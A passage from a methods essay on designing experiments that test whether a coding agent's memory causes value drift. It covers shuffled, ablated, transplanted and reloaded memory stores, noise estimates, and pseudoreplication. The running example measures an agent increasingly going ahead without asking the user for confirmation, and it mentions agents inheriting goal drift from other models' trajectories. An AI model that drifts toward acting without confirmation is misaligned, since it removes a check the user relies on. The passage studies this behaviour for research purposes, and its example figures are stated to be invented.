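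Evidence about goals would be more relevant to values than any of these measures. According to Choi and colleagues, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can inherit drift from a goal when they continue trajectories generated by other models. An agent that does this may have adopted a different goal, or it may just be continuing the pattern of actions in the trajectory. Giving it the original goal in a task unlike anything in the inherited trajectory would help distinguish these two possibilities.

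## Running the three conditions in one experiment

None of the studies of borrowed histories tested order, content and origin on the same memories, so their results can't show which of the three matters most for a given agent. A single study of the coding agent could show this by comparing at least seven versions of the agent. An error in preparing any version could be mistaken for a real effect, so the experimenter should first check that each manipulation took place.

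### Four conditions for an ablation

Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found several such mistakes in their own work, *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. In their system, agents divide up a long question and pass their findings to one another. An optional memory saves the system's reasoning on each question and retrieves similar reasoning for later ones. In early comparisons with the memory on and off, it seemed to help. After the corrections, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with the memory on, across eight sets of up to 100 questions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to +4.6, so they could not detect a benefit. They drew four requirements from their mistakes: the component ran, the runs were independent, only the named factor varied, and the effect exceeded run-to-run noise.

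The memory never ran in Son and colleagues' early comparisons. The system saved its reasoning but never retrieved it, so both versions worked without memory and any difference between them had another cause. Son and colleagues now count how often each component acts and print the count in the summary of every run. They also send one question with the memory on and one with it off, and require the retrieval step to appear only in the first. Testing only with the memory off wouldn't be enough, because a memory that nobody had set up would also pass.

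A component can also fail to run because the agent ignores it. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained one agent with six special memory tools. The agent tried to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses and never saved anything that it later retrieved and used, so deleting its memories would have changed nothing, whatever they contained.

The runs in Son and colleagues' early work weren't independent either. Their system retrieved saved reasoning on similar questions, so when they ran the same questions again, it could retrieve its own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had saved reasoning. On one dataset, scores rose with every repeat in all six groups of runs, which would happen by chance about six times in 10,000. Clearing the saved reasoning between runs lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

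The largest error came from a second difference between the two versions. The researchers had fixed a fault in the step that extracts the letter of the chosen option from the model's answer, but only in one version. As a result, the memory appeared to add 37 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. With the same extraction step in both versions, the gain was one point.

Running the conditions at different times can introduce a second difference between them. The version with memory always ran first, and across the eight comparisons the system gave up on 20 questions without memory and one with it. Son and colleagues left a further comparison out of the average because its questions overlapped with others. In that comparison, an outage late in the second run contributed to 17 failures without memory, compared with one with memory. Memory appeared to raise the score by 7.1 points when failures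 were counted as wrong answers, but to lower it by 0.6 when they were excluded. The coding agent's tests also need a rule for counting failed runs, because if a run crashes before the agent reaches the deletion, the agent has neither asked for confirmation nor gone ahead without it.

To measure noise, the researchers compared repeated runs of the same version. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points on one dataset and 5.2 on another, so a single score could easily be 9 or 10 points from the average. Every difference they had planned to report between their system and its competitors was smaller than that. The difference between two independent runs is noisier than either run by a factor of √2, so a difference between single runs of two systems would have to exceed 13 or 14 points to stand out from the noise.

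The leftover reasoning caused much of this noise. When Son and colleagues cleared that reasoning between runs, the standard deviations fell to 0.3 and 0.7 points. An experimenter should therefore meet the other conditions before estimating the noise. All these figures come from one system answering factual questions, but none of the errors depends on what a test measures, so each could just as easily create an apparent change in values.

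### Checks for shuffling, ablation and yoking

Each condition becomes a different check in each part of the study:

| Condition | Shuffled | Ablated | Yoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulation took place | The model's input has the same entries in a new order | The category is in the input with the full store and absent with the ablated one | The recipient's input contains the donor's entries and none of its own |
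| Runs were independent | Every replay starts from an empty store | Every test starts from a fresh copy of the ablated store | The donor's store stays frozen while the recipient takes the tests |
| Only the named factor varied | Wording, dates and total length match | Filler matches the deleted entries in length and format | Files, settings and tests match, and only the persona differs |
| The effect exceeded the noise | It is larger than the variation between repeats of one order | It is larger than the variation between several sets of filler | It is larger than the variation between repeats with one store |

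The coding agent writes a note at the end of every session, including test sessions, so the tests can easily stop being independent. If the agent goes ahead without asking in the first test and records a success, that note can affect the second test. Restoring the memory store before each test prevents this.

Son and colleagues recommend checking that only one factor varied by comparing the complete requests that the two versions send to the model. The requests should differ in exactly one field. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, includes a "condition contract" that lists everything two memory conditions must share and the only fields in which they may differ. Writing this list before the experiment forces the experimenter to decide, for example, whether a change in prompt length is part of the manipulation or a fault in it.

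A manipulation can also work perfectly but still reach only some of the tests. In Son and colleagues' corrected experiment, the memory had something to retrieve for only 24% of the questions they checked. If the coding agent retrieves its notes about confirmation in a quarter of the tests, and removing them lowers its rate of going ahead by 20 percentage points in those tests, the drift score falls by only 0.05. The experimenter should report the share of tests that the manipulation reached alongside the average effect.

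The share of questions with something to retrieve can be misleading when tests begin with the same instructions. Son and colleagues' system sometimes retrieved old reasoning only because two questions had these instructions in common. Without the instructions, the share fell from 10% to 1% in one dataset and from 16% to 7% in another. Value tests often open with identical instructions, so an agent may load notes that resemble the instructions but are unrelated to the situation in the test.

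### Reloading the agent's own store

To test an altered store, the experimenter has to export the original, change it and load the changed version. Exporting and loading can also damage the store. If the export drops the dates from the coding agent's notes, the shuffled store will lack them too, and the experimenter may attribute the effect of the missing dates to the shuffling.

The *reload control* tests for this. The experimenter exports the agent's own store, reloads it unchanged and gives the agent the usual tests. The score should match the one from the original store, apart from noise. Goyal and Ray point out that memory products already support export, import and rebuilding the search index, but that researchers rarely measure how much these steps reduce accuracy.

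Alisch and colleagues used a control of this kind in their live simulation. They restarted it from the saved state with the two agents' memories exchanged, and once with nothing exchanged. A failed import does not explain the silence of the authoritarian agent and of the ordinary agent that received its memory. Both were running normally after the restart, since according to the logs they woke 92 and 90 times and completed 46 and 45 turns.

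A study with a reload control needs a yoked transplant only into an agent that differs from the donor. Transplanting the store into an exact copy of the donor can't show an effect of choice, and it is the same procedure as the reload control, which loads the store into a fresh installation of the same agent.

### A study of the coding agent

Twenty copies of the coding agent each work through thirty sessions with a different simulated user and project. The experimenter keeps all twenty histories, including those in which the agent hardly changed. The score is the share of test tasks in which the agent goes ahead without asking, so a positive drift score means it asks less often. A fresh agent goes ahead in 10% of tasks. The drift scores below are invented averages over the twenty histories.

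| Version | What the experimenter does | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | Tests the agent with its original store | 0.40 |
| Reloaded | Exports the store and loads it unchanged | 0.40 |
| Entries shuffled | Puts the finished notes in a new order | 0.38 |
| Replay, original order | Has the agent write new notes from the same events | 0.25 |
| Replay, new order | Does the same with the events reordered | 0.24 |
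| Category replaced | Puts neutral filler in place of the notes about confirmation | 0.12 |
| Transplanted | Loads the store into an agent with another persona | 0.33 |

The last score subtracts the recipient's own baseline. If a cautious persona goes ahead in 4% of tasks with an empty store and in 37% with the donor's notes, its drift score is 0.33.

Part of the original 0.40 may come from having a long history, whatever it contains. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of one model a short personality questionnaire before and after thirty rounds of discussion about a budget. The total change across five traits, ignoring direction, averaged 1.68 points for copies that discussed the budget and 0.76 for copies that had the same background document but no discussion. A third group wrote about the budget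 alone, with the same number of calls to the model, and changed by 1.45 points, so about three-quarters of the extra change occurred without discussion. A similar control for the coding agent would be thirty sessions of work in which the question of confirmation never comes up.

### What each comparison supports

The reloaded store gives the same score as the original, which suggests that exporting and loading did no harm. The score would also be the same if the import had silently failed and the agent had kept reading its old store. Loading the copy onto a machine that has never held the original rules out that failure.

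Shuffling the entries lowers the drift score by only 0.02, but the order in which the agent reads its notes could still affect many individual decisions without changing the average much. In *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose between four ways of collecting data, using a record of how well earlier choices had worked. When its memory held 16 records and discarded the oldest first, loading the same events in a different order changed about 57% of its decisions, after a correction for random variation, but lowered their average quality only from 0.673 to 0.668.

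Their correction is simple enough to use with value tests. They ran every condition twice and calculated

excess disagreement = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within each condition

Suppose the coding agent acts differently in 14% of tasks when the order of its notes changes, and in 12% when the test is repeated with the same order. The difference is only two points, so order has little effect on individual decisions either. If the first figure were 40%, the difference would be 28 points, and the average would have changed little because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

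Replacing the notes about confirmation with filler has the largest effect, lowering the drift score by 0.28. This supports the idea that the content of those notes contributes to drift, but the filler might instead have made the agent more careful. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested a language model driving a simulated car on a motorway as traffic joined from a slip road. The model avoided a collision in 51% of tests with no memory and in 80% when the researchers added roughly 800 tokens of irrelevant text to each prompt. With the added text, it braked more often in the first few seconds.

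To measure such an effect in the coding agent, the experimenter can replace an equal number of notes on other subjects with the same filler. If the drift score then falls from 0.40 to 0.36, replacing notes of any kind may account for about 0.04 of the 0.28. Adding the filler to an empty store would be less informative, because a fresh agent goes ahead in only 10% of tasks, and even filler that made it much more careful could lower the score by at most 0.10.

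The transplant produces a drift score of 0.33 in an agent that made none of the choices behind the notes, so the notes alone can cause most of a change of this size. The remaining 0.07 could arise because the agent's persona affects how strongly it responds to the notes, or because the notes mention the donor by name or describe its habits in a way that doesn't fit the recipient's instructions. Transplanting a third agent's notes into both personas would help separate these explanations, because those notes would fit neither persona especially well.

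When the agent writes new notes about the same events, the drift score falls from 0.40 to 0.25. This fits the idea that the agent's notes and choices reinforced each other, since a replay breaks the link between them. But the replay may also have left out something the agent could see while working, such as a file. And if the experimenter had kept only the histories with the most drift, the score would tend to fall anyway, for the reason given in the discussion of event replay.

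None of the seven versions directly tests whether making a choice affects the agent that makes it. Testing this would require new sessions in which some copies decide whether to ask and others have that decision made for them at random.

### Comparing one replay with another

The effect of the order of events is the difference between the two replays, 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. An experimenter who compared the reordered replay with the agent's original memory would get 0.16 and might conclude that order explains 40% of the drift. But that difference has two parts:

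0.40 − 0.24 = (0.40 − 0.25) + (0.25 − 0.24) = 0.15 + 0.01

The first part comes from writing the notes again, which happens in both replays, and only the second comes from the new order. *ReplayLens*, by Xu and colleagues, uses the same kind of baseline. It feeds the unchanged history to the same memory-writing system that processes the altered histories, starting from the same initial state, so that rewriting can't account for the difference.

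One replay in each order isn't enough, because an agent given identical events can behave differently from one run to the next. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, ran four memory systems five times on the same ten episodes, repeating the writing, retrieval and answering each time. One system's accuracy on one task had a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. *MEME* attributes this mainly to the many model calls the system makes when it answers a question. Variation of this size could easily hide or imitate an effect of order in a single pair of replays.

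A difference of 0.01 also leaves open the possibility that the constraints on reordering kept the new orders too much like the old one.

### Effects that overlap

The differences in the study are 0.02 for the order of the notes, 0.01 for the order of events, 0.28 for the notes about confirmation, 0.15 for rewriting and 0.07 for the persona. They add up to 0.53, which is more than the original drift of 0.40. The total can exceed the drift because each difference measures the effect of changing one thing while leaving the rest in place, and two changes can remove the same part of the drift.

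An eighth version of the agent could show where the overlap lies. Suppose the experimenter replays the events in their original order and then replaces the new notes about confirmation with filler, and the drift score is 0.10:

| | Notes about confirmation kept | Replaced by filler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Rewritten notes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The notes about confirmation account for 0.28 of the drift in the original stores but only 0.15 in the rewritten ones. The 0.13 difference disappears whether the experimenter rewrites the notes or replaces them, so adding 0.15 for rewriting to 0.28 for content counts that 0.13 twice. The notes probably account for less drift in the rewritten stores because the agent's strongest notes were about confirmation, and it wrote milder ones in the replay.

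Differences can also add up to less than the total drift, as they did with the redundant categories of notes. Shapley values would divide the total exactly but hide the overlap that the table shows.

### Counting histories instead of answers

Each version of the agent produces 8,000 answers, 400 for each of twenty histories. The 400 answers from one history all depend on the same thirty notes, so the 8,000 answers are not independent observations. If those notes are unusual, all 400 answers will reflect that.

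*Pseudoreplication* is the mistake of counting related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a simulated network, which count as only one independent observation. It recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. For the coding agent, the experimenter subtracts one drift score from the other within each history and analyses the twenty differences.

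Suppose the true effect of a manipulation varies between histories with a standard deviation of 0.15. With H histories and m answers per history for each version,

standard error = √(0.15² / H + s² / (H × m))

where s² is the variance of the difference between two single answers, one from each version. It can't exceed 0.5 if the answers are independent. Using that maximum gives:

| Histories | Answers per history | Total answers per version | Standard error |
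|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 80,000 | 0.034 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.019 |

More answers reduce only the second term, so with twenty histories the standard error can't fall below 0.15/√20, or about 0.034. Spreading the same 8,000 answers over eighty histories nearly halves the standard error. An experimenter who treated those answers as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.5/8,000), or about 0.008. The shuffling effect of 0.02 would then seem well supported, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, when it is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. Even the 0.07 difference in the transplant is borderline significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.00 to 0.14.

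Jia and Li's driving agent shows that results from a single history can mislead. They built its memory from eight practice drives and tested it on 100 others. With one retrieval method, it avoided collisions in 67% of the tests, compared with 51% for an agent without memory. They then built nine more memories in the same way from different practice drives. With these, the agent avoided collisions in only 11% to 37% of tests. Averaged over all ten memories, having a memory lowered the rate of collision avoidance by about 20 percentage points. Thousands more tests of the first memory would have measured its benefit more precisely without showing that the other memories lacked it.

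Agents that interact need even more care. Zheng and colleagues ran their discussions in groups of eight and treated each group as one observation, because its members had influenced one another. If answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor of

1 + (8 − 1)ρ

Measured correlations between agents in the same group reached about 0.13, which inflates the variance by a factor of up to 1.91, so eight agents could carry as much information as only four independent ones. Counting groups instead of agents shows how weak small studies are. With three groups in each of two conditions, there are only twenty ways to assign the groups, so an exact two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 0.10. If the twenty coding agents all worked on one project and read one another's messages, the study would have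 only one independent history, however many memory stores it produced.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the independent unit may be a model, a prompt or a session, depending on what the researchers vary. Alisch and colleagues averaged ten saved points for each donor-recipient pair and analysed the twenty averages. That suits a claim about recipients, but the sample size for a claim about donors is one, because all twenty pairs shared the same donor.

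The test tasks raise the same issue. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of an agent benchmark, averaged the differences within each task and treated the task as the unit of analysis, because its conclusions were meant to apply to tasks in general. If the coding agent always faces the same forty tasks, twenty histories can support a claim about how histories affect its behavior on those tasks, but a claim about asking for confirmation in general would also need a wide range of tasks.

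### Running the study on a limited budget

Some versions of the agent take far more work to run than others. Reloading, shuffling, replacing and transplanting notes all use finished stores, so the experimenter only has to run the tests. In a replay, the agent also has to write the notes again. Three replays of each of the twenty histories take 20 × 3 × 30 = 1,800 writing sessions for a single order.

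The original and reloaded stores should be tested first. If their scores differ by more than the noise, every later comparison that uses an exported store is in doubt, and finding this out early wastes much less work. It makes sense to replace the notes about confirmation next, and to run this alongside the version in which the same filler replaces other notes. The effect could be large, and a developer who only wants to repair the agent could stop there. Shuffling and transplanting the existing stores takes little extra work.

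An experimenter who wants to know how the drift arose needs the replays, starting with the one in the original order, because it is useful on its own and is needed to interpret the reordered one. If the drift almost vanishes when the agent rewrites its notes in the original order, the experimenter should find out what the replay left out before running a second one.

Twenty histories may be too few to detect an effect of order. With a standard error of 0.034, the study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports that agents with memory predicted what would happen next in ALFWorld's household tasks with 38.0% accuracy when similar tasks came together and 42.4% when the tasks came in a mixed order. Prediction accuracy isn't a measure of values, but if order changed the coding agent's drift score by the same 0.044, the study would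 need more than ninety histories to have the same chance of detecting it.

Running a few versions on many histories is therefore better than running every version on a few histories. Collecting fewer test answers per history can help free resources for more histories. With twenty histories, cutting the answers from 400 to 100 per history raises the standard error only from 0.034 to 0.037.

A small pilot can give a poor estimate of how many histories the study needs. Jia and Li also tested a memory that condensed the practice drives into at most eight rules. With each of the first five sets of drives, the agent avoided collisions in 97% or 98% of tests, so the choice of drives seemed hardly to matter. With five new sets, the figures were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%.

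The experimenter should choose the main comparison before seeing any results. Six comparisons at the usual 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive if they were independent. Within each history, the versions should take their tests in a random order so that a temporary slowdown or a model update doesn't affect one version more than the others.
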